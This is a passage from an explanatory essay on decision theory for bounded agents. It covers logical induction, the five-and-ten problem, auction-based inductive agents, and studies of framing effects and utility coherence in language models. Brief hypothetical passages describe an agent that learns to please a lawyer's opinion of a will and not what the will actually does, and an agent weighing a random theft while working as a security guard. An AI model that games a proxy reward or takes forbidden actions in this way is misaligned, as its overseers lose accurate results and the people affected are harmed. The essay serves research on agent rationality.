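An error that hardly matters for an even bet makes the third pair of values useless. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar warning about conditional probabilities. On day 17, a logical inductor might have a credence of 0.01 in ψ but 0.12 in "φ and ψ", which would make φ 1,200% probable given ψ. They therefore cap conditional probabilities at 100%.

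The problem is worst when credences are low and proofs come late. If the process has published the relevant equivalences by day n, traders can raise their stakes without risk, as they did with a single pair. The errors then shrink faster than any credence that falls by a fixed percentage a day. If the proofs come later, traders have to risk money while they wait and can't raise their stakes as freely. An agent comparing two descriptions of a very unlikely flood could then keep making large mistakes with each new pair, even though its credences in the two descriptions were nearly equal.

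### What an agent gains

In constructive decision theory, the organiser could keep the impossible row forever, and so could always value the two guarantees differently. Under logical induction, that difference is a mistake that the agent will correct. Once the theory refutes "A and not A'", the probability that a logical inductor assigns to that sentence must approach zero, and so must the difference in value between the two guarantees.

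The inductor will also begin to correct the mistake before it has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, for any efficiently generated sequence of variables, the difference between the inductor's current expectation and what it expects its later expectation to be approaches zero. Once the inductor has learned the pattern, if it expects to value a guarantee at 8 next week, it will already have lowered its current value from 12 to about 8.

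*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) assumes a related principle for agents that refine their values. Such an agent can divide an option A into more specific options, such as "A and B" and "A and not B", and work out a probability and a value for each. The principle requires the agent's present value for A to equal the average it expects to find afterward. This is a weaker form of the unpacking rule, because A needs to match its unpacked form only in expectation.

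Suppose an agent values "hold the concert" at 6 and hasn't considered whether to hold it indoors or outdoors. It expects to find that one is worth 9 and the other 3, but doesn't know which. If it thinks it is equally likely to choose either, the average is 6, so its present value is correct. Thinking is still worthwhile because the agent can then choose the one worth 9. This explains well why an agent should examine its options more closely, but it doesn't make the agent value equivalent descriptions equally. The agent could value A at 12 and the equivalent A' at 8 and expect both values to stay the same.

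Logical induction gives little help to the organiser, who has to sign a contract by Friday. There is no useful bound on how long a logical inductor takes to bring the two values close together. The criterion allows a finite loss, which can still bankrupt an agent with finite wealth. A logical inductor also can't decide what to think about, so it wouldn't work on the organiser's two guarantees before the other sentences in its language, as the organiser would like. Garrabrant and colleagues list the ability to decide what to think about as a requirement that their algorithm fails to meet. Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on such problems, still presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to unproved statements, and contrasts it with agents that search for a proof within a fixed budget and can only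 report whether they found one.

Logical induction also doesn't determine what U should be. If the theory contains a symbol for utility but no axioms about it except that it lies between 0 and 1, the deductive process never outputs anything that would settle a bet on whether a concert is better than an empty hall. The prices of such bets still converge, and equivalent sentences still end up with equal values, but those values depend on the details of the algorithm. Demski's agent therefore needs some source of evidence about its utility, such as axioms or feedback, before its estimates mean anything.

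Logical induction also doesn't allow an agent to keep preferring one wording after it has the proof. Once U × 1(φ) and U × 1(ψ) are proved equal, a lasting difference between their expectations would let a trader profit forever.

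## Choosing actions without logical omniscience

*Math for AI safety* suggests that an agent could use a logical inductor's prices to judge whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate with it in a game. Using these prices to choose the option with the highest expected reward can fail, because one of the programs the agent has to predict is its own.

Under logical induction, value estimates are least reliable for sentences with very low credence, such as "I take the option that I am about to reject."

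### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own program, it may already know that it will take the $10. Its credence in taking the $5 is then zero, and its expected utility given that it takes the $5 is 0/0.

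Suppose the agent uses proofs instead of credences. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.
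2. P is then true. The first half holds because the agent gets $5. The second half holds because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
3. The agent's own logic can follow steps 1 and 2, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. So P has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

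Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent has made no logical mistake. It could look for the shortest proof about each bill's value and act on that, which works here. But in a world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be a misleading one like P.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) constructs a logical inductor with the same fault. One trader has most of the market's money and bets that the agent would get nothing if it took the $10. The bet is conditional, so the trader gets its money back if the agent takes the $5. Based on the market's prices, the agent does take the $5, so the trader can make the same bet the next day. This can repeat forever while the agent's credences satisfy the logical induction criterion. Sam Eisenstat replies in a comment that an inductor which gives full credence to everything already proved would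 solve this problem. But that won't help an agent that can't prove what its options pay, which is the case logical induction was supposed to cover.

The usual remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally. If it takes any action whose credence falls below 1%, it learns what the $10 is worth and takes the $5 on only about 1% of days. However, 1% is far too often for a disastrous action, and an action taken unpredictably may not have the same results as one taken regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. The agent might get away with one random theft, but nobody would hire it if its policy was to steal.

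A variant of the five-and-ten problem from Garrabrant shows how much this can cost. The agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets $100 times its own market's credence that it will take the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would earn close to $105 a day, while one that reliably took the $10 would earn close to $10. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so on any given day taking the $10 brings in $5 more than taking the $5, and the agent learns to take the $10.

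Perhaps the agent should estimate an action's consequences without using conditional expectations. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that an agent is open to a Dutch book if these estimates differ from its conditional expectations. But the post also says that agents who use conditional expectations behave foolishly in a related puzzle called Troll Bridge.

### The adversarial offer

In the five-and-ten problem there is at least a right answer for a logically omniscient agent to give. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice that no such agent can face without contradiction. The *Simplified Adversarial Offer* has two options:

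- a₀ pays 1/2.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program takes a₀ when run on this same choice, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent has a deterministic program, always takes the option that pays more, and knows every logical truth, including what its program will do. If it is going to take a₀, it knows that a₁ pays 1, so it takes a₁. If it is going to take a₁, it knows that a₁ pays 0, so it takes a₀. Either way, it takes the option it knew it wouldn't take. So no such agent can exist, even though anyone with a copy of an agent's program could make that agent this offer.

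The action a₁ is worth 1 if the agent doesn't take it, but 0 if the agent does. Jeffrey's theory sensibly uses 0 as the desirability of "I take a₁". But an omniscient agent that takes a₀ assigns that sentence credence 0, so calculating its desirability again requires dividing by zero.

The offer is artificial, but games have a somewhat similar structure because each player tries to predict another who may benefit from making the prediction wrong.

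### Promises and records

Oesterheld and colleagues study an agent that faces a new choice every day, forever, and they don't try to say what it should do in any single choice. Each option is a term in some language, so the agent chooses between descriptions, not sets of worlds. It picks one and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines no reward for the options it didn't pick. The agent aims only to maximise the current day's reward.

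Each day the agent also estimates the reward it is about to get. A *hypothesis* recommends an option and promises a reward. It can be any rule a computer can follow within some time limit, such as "take the sure payment and promise that amount". A *boundedly rational inductive agent* must satisfy two conditions.

The first is *no overestimation*. If eₜ is the agent's estimate on day t and rₜ is its reward, then

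((e₁ − r₁) + ... + (e_T − r_T)) / T

must eventually stay below any positive number, however small.

The second requirement is *coverage*. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis on any day when it promises more than the agent's own estimate. The agent *tests* a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the total of reward minus promise over all tests so far. The agent may reject a hypothesis on infinitely many days only if the record on those days falls towards minus infinity.

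Neither condition alone guarantees good choices. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects anything, but both can choose arbitrarily badly.

An agent that simply follows whichever hypothesis has brought the highest average reward can favor a worse rule, because it may have tested the better one when the options were worse. Suppose the agent chooses between numbers and receives the number it picks. On the first day it tests "take the largest" on 0.1 and 0.4, and on the second it tests "take the smallest" on 0.6 and 0.9. The worse rule, "take the smallest", earns 0.6, while "take the largest" earns only 0.4. Promises correct for this because "take the largest" can promise 0.4 on the first day and 0.9 on the second, and both promises would be met.

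### Betting on the digits of pi

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and a ticket that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory would require the agent to compute the digit, which nobody can do. The sensible choice is surely the 0.6.

To get this result from the two conditions, we need a series of such bets. On day t, the ticket pays the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi, which is past the 10¹⁰⁰th digit by day 333. We assume that the agent can't predict these digits better than chance.

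1. The hypothesis "take the 0.6 and promise 0.6" always keeps its promise exactly. Its record is 0 however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. After some day, the agent's estimate is never below 0.6.
2. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least 0.6 in the long run.
3. If it takes the ticket on a fraction f of days, its average reward is 0.5f + 0.6(1 − f) = 0.6 − 0.1f. So f must approach zero.

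The agent can't stop taking the ticket altogether, though. The hypothesis "take the ticket and promise 0.9" promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, so the agent must keep testing it. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.4 on average, and the tests can become rarer over time.

If the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, always taking it earns 0.5 on average, and so does always taking the ticket. But a hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 0.49 gains 0.01 per test on average, so its record climbs and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same is true of any promise below 0.5. The agent must therefore average at least (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6, which it can do only by taking the ticket when the sure payment is 0.3 and the payment when it is 0.7.

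### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some algorithm always satisfies both conditions. The algorithm gives every hypothesis an account and holds an auction each day. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

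Here are four days of choosing between a ticket and a sure 0.6. The first hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.9, and the second recommends the sure payment and promises 0.6. Both hypotheses start with a balance of 1. The digits are made up.

| Day | Balance of the first | Its bid | Bid of the second | The agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | the ticket | 1 |
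| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | the ticket | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | the sure payment | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | the sure payment | 0.6 |

The first hypothesis has lost most of its money and can't win again without help. But a good hypothesis might also lose its money through bad luck at the start, so the real algorithm pays every hypothesis an allowance. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, while the total paid out per day shrinks towards zero. In one version, the ith hypothesis on the list gets 1/(n × i²) on day n.

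The agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the allowances it has paid out. With this schedule, they come to less than 24 by the millionth day, so the average overestimate is at most 0.000024. But the thousandth hypothesis could not afford to bid 0.6 until a day whose number has more than 260,000 digits. Caspar Oesterheld, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), describes the choice of schedule as a balancing act, since with larger allowances the agent finds good hypotheses sooner but also follows more nonsense.

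The auction takes little computation. Once the hypotheses have bid, the agent only has to find the highest bid, while a logical inductor has to search for a whole set of consistent prices. The agent needs only slightly more time than it allows its hypotheses. If it had just the same amount, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would reject that hypothesis forever without testing it.

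### What the agent earns

The argument about the sure 0.6 generalises. If the agent can easily identify an option that gives at least some easily computed reward each day, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. In the adversarial offer, a₀ guarantees 1/2 and a₁ gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent takes a₀ on all but a vanishing fraction of days. This holds even though a₁ would have given 1 on the days when the agent took a₀.

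The result for the ticket also generalises. Suppose an option's payoffs are random with an easily computed mean, or look random to the agent because no sufficiently fast rule can pick out infinitely many days on which their average differs from that mean. The agent then earns at least that mean in the long run. So when the options are lotteries with easily computed means, the agent learns to maximise expected reward, although neither condition mentions probability.

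Researchers who study repeated choices more often ask agents to minimise *regret*, which is how much more an agent would have earned by following the best of a set of advisers. Calculating regret requires a reward for options the agent didn't take, and minimising it can favour a policy that earns less when the environment predicts the agent. Suppose the environment calculates the probability p that the agent takes a₁, then puts 1/4 + p/2 in a₁ and p/4 more than that in a₂. An agent that always takes a₁ earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because a₂ contains 1. An agent that always takes a₂ earns only 0.25 but has no regret, because both options contain the same amount.

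Oesterheld and colleagues' agent would learn to take a₁. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show that a reinforcement learner that estimates the value of each action can settle on a policy only if the policy's actions are the best ones given that policy. Such a learner can't settle on always taking a₁, because a₁ isn't the best action given that policy.

### Playing against another learner

Two of these agents can also play a game against each other every day, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.3, so each agent averages at least that in the long run.

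Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves, such as constant cooperation, some pair of agents satisfies both conditions and comes as close as we like to that pattern. Each agent is trying to maximise only the current day's reward, so they don't cooperate out of fear of retaliation.

Cooperation is easiest to understand when the agents are exact copies. Whenever a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins one agent's auction, its copy wins the other's, so defecting always gives a reward of 0.3 and cooperating always gives 0.7. But Oesterheld said on AXRP that agents with fairly simple hypotheses generally learned to defect in experiments, and was unsure whether cooperation could arise without tuning the two auctions to be exact copies.

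The proof of the folk theorem also reveals a weakness in the coverage condition. It constructs agents that test tempting hypotheses only on days when the other player is doing the most harm it can. "Defect and promise 1" then gets a very bad record, partly because of when the agent tests it. So a bad record is weaker evidence against a hypothesis than it seems, unless the hypothesis makes promises it can keep on any day.

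### Two wordings of one option

The concert organiser valued one wording of the seating guarantee at 12, the other at 8, and renting out the hall at 10. Dividing by 20 gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose the organiser faces this choice every day, sometimes with the first wording and sometimes with the second, and that the concert always yields 0.4.

At first, the organiser might follow a hypothesis that promises 0.6 for the first wording. Every test lowers that hypothesis's record by 0.2, while "rent out the hall and promise 0.5" always earns what it promises, so the organiser learns to rent out the hall under either wording. If the concert paid 0.6 instead, the organiser would learn to hold it under either wording. In both cases, the organiser's estimates for the two kinds of day become equal, except on a vanishing fraction of days. The organiser can therefore learn that the guarantees pay the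 same without having a proof that they are equivalent.

Similarly, a trader can't keep charging the organiser for the preferred wording every day. If keeping the old contract pays 0.4 and exchanging it pays 0.35 after the fee, the organiser must average at least 0.4 in the long run, so the average fee falls to zero. The total still grows without bound, because the organiser has to test the hypothesis "Pay the fee and promise 1" infinitely often, and each test costs 0.05. Logical induction offers stronger protection than this.

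The agent makes only one estimate a day, for the option it takes, so the theory doesn't assign a value to every sentence. No rule connects the agent's estimate for "A or B" with its estimates for A and B. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

The theory also doesn't require equivalent options to bring equal rewards. The environment calculates the reward from the text of the option the agent picks. If whoever sets the rewards adds 0.1 for the first guarantee because they like how it sounds, the agent will learn to prefer that wording, and a proof of equivalence won't change that preference. Invariance allows this if the agent values signing those particular words, but the theory works the same way whether or not we describe the agent's values like that. Under the theory, an agent learns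 to correct its mistakes about how much reward an option will bring, but someone else has to decide what deserves a reward.

### Results that never come back

Suppose someone is choosing between two equivalent clauses for a will. They will never see what either clause does, so no reward can correct a mistaken preference between them. Demski's button example has a similar problem. Never pressing the button is worth −10, but the agent cannot observe on any day that it will never press it. A designer could reward the agent for something it can observe, such as a lawyer's opinion of the will, but the agent would then learn to please the lawyer.

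The agent also has to act on advice to find out whether it is good. Oesterheld contrasts this with prediction, where we can ignore a forecast and still check later whether it was right. But if someone tells us to exercise more and we don't, we never learn whether we should have. A logical inductor can test a new trader by giving it a tiny amount of money, which barely affects prices, but an agent that makes choices has to do everything a hypothesis recommends or not test it at all.

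This makes the coverage condition dangerous for choices that can't be undone. One example is the hypothesis "drink from the unlabelled bottle and promise 1". If such a bottle is always available, the agent must drink from one infinitely often or violate the condition, and the theory makes no exception for tests that would kill the agent.

### One day at a time

The theory gives no guarantee about any particular day, so an agent can't use it to decide what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture tomorrow. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory could provide those odds, and settle for agents that learn good betting habits over a long series of choices.

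The agent also ignores future rewards. We should expect it to learn to take a blue box that brings a high reward today, even if doing so brings low rewards for the next thousand days. If a task comes in short episodes, we can avoid this by treating a plan for a whole episode as one option. For other tasks, Oesterheld suggests letting hypotheses promise a discounted total of future rewards and paying the winner gradually as those rewards arrive.

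The difficulty is that a hypothesis with a long plan has to keep winning auctions to finish it. If other hypotheses win a random 1% of auctions, a hundred-step plan has only a 37% chance of running without interruption. The hypothesis has to bid less to allow for this, and may then lose to one with a worse but shorter plan. Oesterheld thinks the extension probably works but has not analysed it in detail.

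*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach that does allow planning. Its agents keep Bayesian probabilities and predict their own actions along with everything else. They choose the action that would lead them to expect the best outcome if they learned they were taking it, so an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its copy cooperates. In games, these agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. Such an equilibrium doesn't obviously exclude false beliefs about actions the agent never takes, which caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem.

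These results assume that the agent gives some credence to a correct description of the universe, including the agent, which is hard to arrange. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, is harder to compute than any of those environments. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with *reflective oracles*, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, describes these oracles as more powerful than any existing computer. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can run on an ordinary computer, but it can't plan ahead.

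## Language models choosing between written outcomes

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, and developers make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by training one to answer questions. To find out which of two outcomes a model prefers, researchers normally have to describe both in words. Experimenters usually do the same with people, but people also have direct experience of things like feeling rain and spending money. A language model has learned about these mostly from sentences, so it is an obvious place to look for preferences that attach to sentences rather than to worlds.

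Models are also convenient subjects because researchers can give the same model both wordings many times. A person who has read "ninety will live" may remember it when they reach "ten will not live", but a model normally has no record of previous conversations. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compare the principles that models endorse with their choices in specific situations. They recommend a new conversation for every prompt because, they say, models often adjust their later answers to be consistent with earlier ones in the same conversation. The drawback is that a model tested this way has not compared the two wordings.

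### Fitting a utility function to 500 sentences

In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known study of what models prefer, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and gave 23 models pairs from it. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and put the options in both orders, because models don't always give the same answer twice.

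They then fitted a utility function to the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose less poverty has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0.2 and both variances are 0.5. The formula then gives Φ(0.8), so the model should choose less poverty about 79% of the time.

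This formula predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

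Mazeika and colleagues also ran an experiment that roughly tests Jeffrey's averaging rule. Under this rule, the utility of "a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028" should equal the average of the utilities of the possible winners, weighted by their chances. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, even though the prompt did not state the chances. This is more than transitivity requires, and it suggests that large models' values for general and specific descriptions are at least roughly connected.

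The rest of these results provide almost no evidence about invariance, because each outcome on the list has only one wording. An agent that always prefers the sentence with more letters, for example, has preferences that never form a cycle, and the number of letters is a utility function that fits them perfectly. But it values "not not A" more than A, and it values most other pairs of equivalent sentences differently too. Any agent that assigns a fixed number to each sentence will look coherent on such a list.

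In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording by translating the prompts into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question and renaming the options. They fitted a separate utility function to each version, and the functions were strongly correlated for both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so the rankings are not an artifact of English or of the option labels. But we can't tell from a correlation between separate fits whether a model prefers an outcome in French to the same outcome in English. If every outcome were worth one point more in French, the correlation would still be perfect. Testing for such a preference would require putting both versions on the same list and having the model choose between them.

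Swapping the order of the two options also changes the wording, and it sometimes changes the model's choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", so they average over the two orders and count such cases as 50–50. The example supports this interpretation, and averaging also makes the utility functions fit better. But it removes one effect of wording before they measure coherence.

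### A 60% chance that it will, a 40% chance that it won't

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) test invariance more directly. They wrote 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and asked seven models for advice. In one decision, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model must recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Each decision also appears with success probabilities of 20%, 40% and 80%.

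If we read the percentages as exact, the two versions are equivalent, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%, so nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. All seven models changed some recommendations, from 22% of cases for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33% of cases, slightly more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so newer models are not necessarily more consistent.

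Some of these changes could be random, since a model may answer the same prompt differently when asked again. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models 32 of the decisions, rewritten in a conversational style, and ran every prompt three times. Two answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while an answer to the gain version disagreed with an answer to the loss version 34.3% of the time. Random variation between runs can't explain a difference that large.

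The wording may also have given the models information. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, just as a speaker who calls a glass half empty may be hinting that it used to be full. More cautious advice would then be reasonable. Models rated the proposed action as riskier in the loss version, especially when the chance of success was only 20%, but we would expect this whether they were responding to a hint or just to the gloomier words. Telling the model that a coin toss had decided the wording would help separate the two explanations.

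Zhang and colleagues tried something similar when they looked for ways to reduce the effect. These are the results for the same three models and 32 decisions:

| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no | Average rise in risk rating in the loss version (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 36.8% | 0.95% | 0.36 |
| Conversational | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Conversational, with an instruction to disregard the wording | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
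| Conversational, with both probabilities stated | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

The instruction in the third row told the models to identify the probabilities of success and failure and base their advice on those, whether the prompt put them in positive or negative terms. The recommendation still changed about three times as often as random variation would predict. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing an agent that recognizes two descriptions as equivalent and still values them differently. But the models had to reply with a few ratings and a brief explanation, so they may not have followed the instruction, in which case the result doesn't show that they considered the equivalence and dismissed it as irrelevant.

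In the last row, the two prompts are identical because both now contain the same sentence, which gives a 60% probability of success and a 40% probability of failure. The remaining 6.7% can therefore only be random variation. The model is no more invariant than before, because the rewriting happens before the model receives the prompt. Jeffrey's theory achieves invariance in much the same way, by putting equivalent sentences into a single class before assigning any values. Rewriting prompts is a useful precaution for anyone who builds an advice service, since complementary probabilities are easy to recognise. It won't work for equivalences in general, because no program can recognise them all.

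### Pairs that are not quite equivalent

The largest effect comes from a voting game. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of it, 20 times each:

- Anyone who chooses A survives. Anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% of people choose B.
- If more than 50% of people choose A, those who chose B die. If more than 50% choose B, everyone survives.

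The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first description and 68.8% with the second. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%, a change that could be due to chance.

Wang and Zhang say the two versions are logically equivalent and include a table of outcomes to prove it. But the table includes outcomes that the prompts don't state. The second description doesn't say what happens to people who choose A if A wins. A game in which they all die would fit the second description and contradict the first. The first doesn't say that people who choose B survive if B wins. The two are equivalent only if we assume that nobody dies unless the text says so. Most readers would probably assume this, but a model that didn't would have a good reason to treat the prompts differently.

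The wording may also affect how a voter expects others to vote. Choosing B makes sense only to help others who choose B, and it is less dangerous if many people are likely to do the same. If all the voters read in the second description that everyone can survive, each can reasonably expect more votes for B. The experiment shows that a prompt can greatly change a model's vote, but it isn't good evidence that the models valued equivalent sentences differently.

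Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were less affected. The share of votes for B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% with visible reasoning and from 5.4% to 81.1% without it. Wang and Zhang call this analysis exploratory. They sorted the responses by whether reasoning was present, so the two groups may contain different models, and the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, used a much larger collection of scenarios, with 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and conflicting duties. They reworded each scenario to emphasise a particular value, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make an option more vivid. On average, the rewording changed the decision 28.6% of the time. As a baseline, they also measured how often an ordinary paraphrase changed the decisions of the three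 small models in their main experiment.

| Change to the text | Decisions changed, by model | Changed by a paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasising a value | 36% to 47% | 18% to 22% |
| Stressing the short or long term | 23% to 38% | 16% to 23% |
| More vivid wording | 9% to 17% | 11% to 19% |

Vivid wording therefore had no more effect than a paraphrase. Emphasising a value had about twice the effect, but the reworded texts are not equivalent to the originals. In one example, a post with a harmful ideology becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator could reasonably delete the first and keep the second. Hwang and colleagues asked for rewordings that preserved the facts, and another model checked the results, but the new texts can still suggest how serious those facts are. The paraphrases are better evidence of a failure of invariance, but we would still need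 to know how often the decisions change when the text stays exactly the same.

Hwang and colleagues found that existing remedies, both special instructions and adjustments to a model's internal activity, made their models more sensitive to framing. Their method, VALIGN, reduced the number of changed decisions for all three kinds of rewording. It gives the model a stable set of values to refer to, pushes its internal activity towards choices that fit those values, and removes the components that respond to time and vividness. Fewer changed decisions are not always better, because a good moderator should sometimes change their mind when a rewording suggests that a post is less harmful than it seemed.

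In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) have a model consider an opposite wording of a question, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise its first response. Across eight models, this reduced the difference in social bias between positively and negatively worded questions by 92% on one benchmark, and overall bias by 93%. The passages in that benchmark deliberately leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct response is always "unknown". A model that gave that answer to everything would show no bias and no difference between wordings. Much of the improvement may therefore come from models answering "unknown" more often, so we can't assume that the method would work as well for choices between outcomes.

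### Prices that don't add up

Even if a model's answers to one kind of question fit a utility function, its answers to another kind may not fit the same one. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For the first, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. For the second, they presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

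In an example with made-up numbers, a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $220, and up to $420 for a flight that costs $360. The first flight is then worth $80 more than its price and the second $60 more, so the second would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's third answer is instead that the second flight could cost $30 more and still be as attractive as the first, no pair of dollar values for the flights fits all three answers.

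Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers, so random variation had little effect on the result. For each model, they found the dollar values that best fit each of nine groups of questions. All six models failed the overall test. Five of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed in every group, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, a model's answers to the two types of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

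These models were inconsistent in a similar way to the gamblers who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. This isn't strictly a failure of invariance, because the two questions are different, and their answers have to agree only if a dollar is worth the same to the person however much they spend. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences, not reporting their own. But the result is a serious warning for anyone who wants to extract one utility function from a model, because the function depends on the type of question. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each type.

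### Making an outcome better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) altered the content of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, writing three progressively weaker and three progressively stronger versions of each. (A made-up example is a series on press freedom that runs from a total ban on newspapers to full legal protection for journalists.) They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers each version to the one before it, a later version should never lose to the same statement more often than an earlier one.

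When the models compared two versions directly, they agreed with the intended order 97% of the time. But the versions' win rates against an unrelated statement followed the whole order in only 59.5% of cases on average. So a model could rank version five above version four and still choose version four more often against an unrelated statement.

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the series counts as a failure. Curves that moved in only one direction still fitted the win rates well, with an average R² of 0.93. However, a model that always rejects all seven versions passes the test. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score even though its win rates hardly changed from one version to the next.

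Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increased with scale, but Ajayi and colleagues did not find this among three sizes of GPT-5.4, where the middle one did best. Reasoning helped all three sizes a lot, but did little for two other models and made another worse.

| Model | Followed the whole order without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
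| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

Since the seven versions describe different outcomes, this experiment doesn't test invariance either. It does show that a utility function can fit a model's choices between fixed sentences without reliably predicting what the model will choose when a sentence changes. This also makes a reversal between two equivalent wordings harder to interpret. If a model sometimes picks an alternative over a better outcome, but would pick a worse outcome over that same alternative, it may not have a settled value for either wording.

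### Preferences or sensitivity to prompts

A model's answer can change with the wording even if the model doesn't prefer one description to another. To say that it has such a preference, we need evidence that its choices reflect a lasting attitude that also shows up elsewhere.

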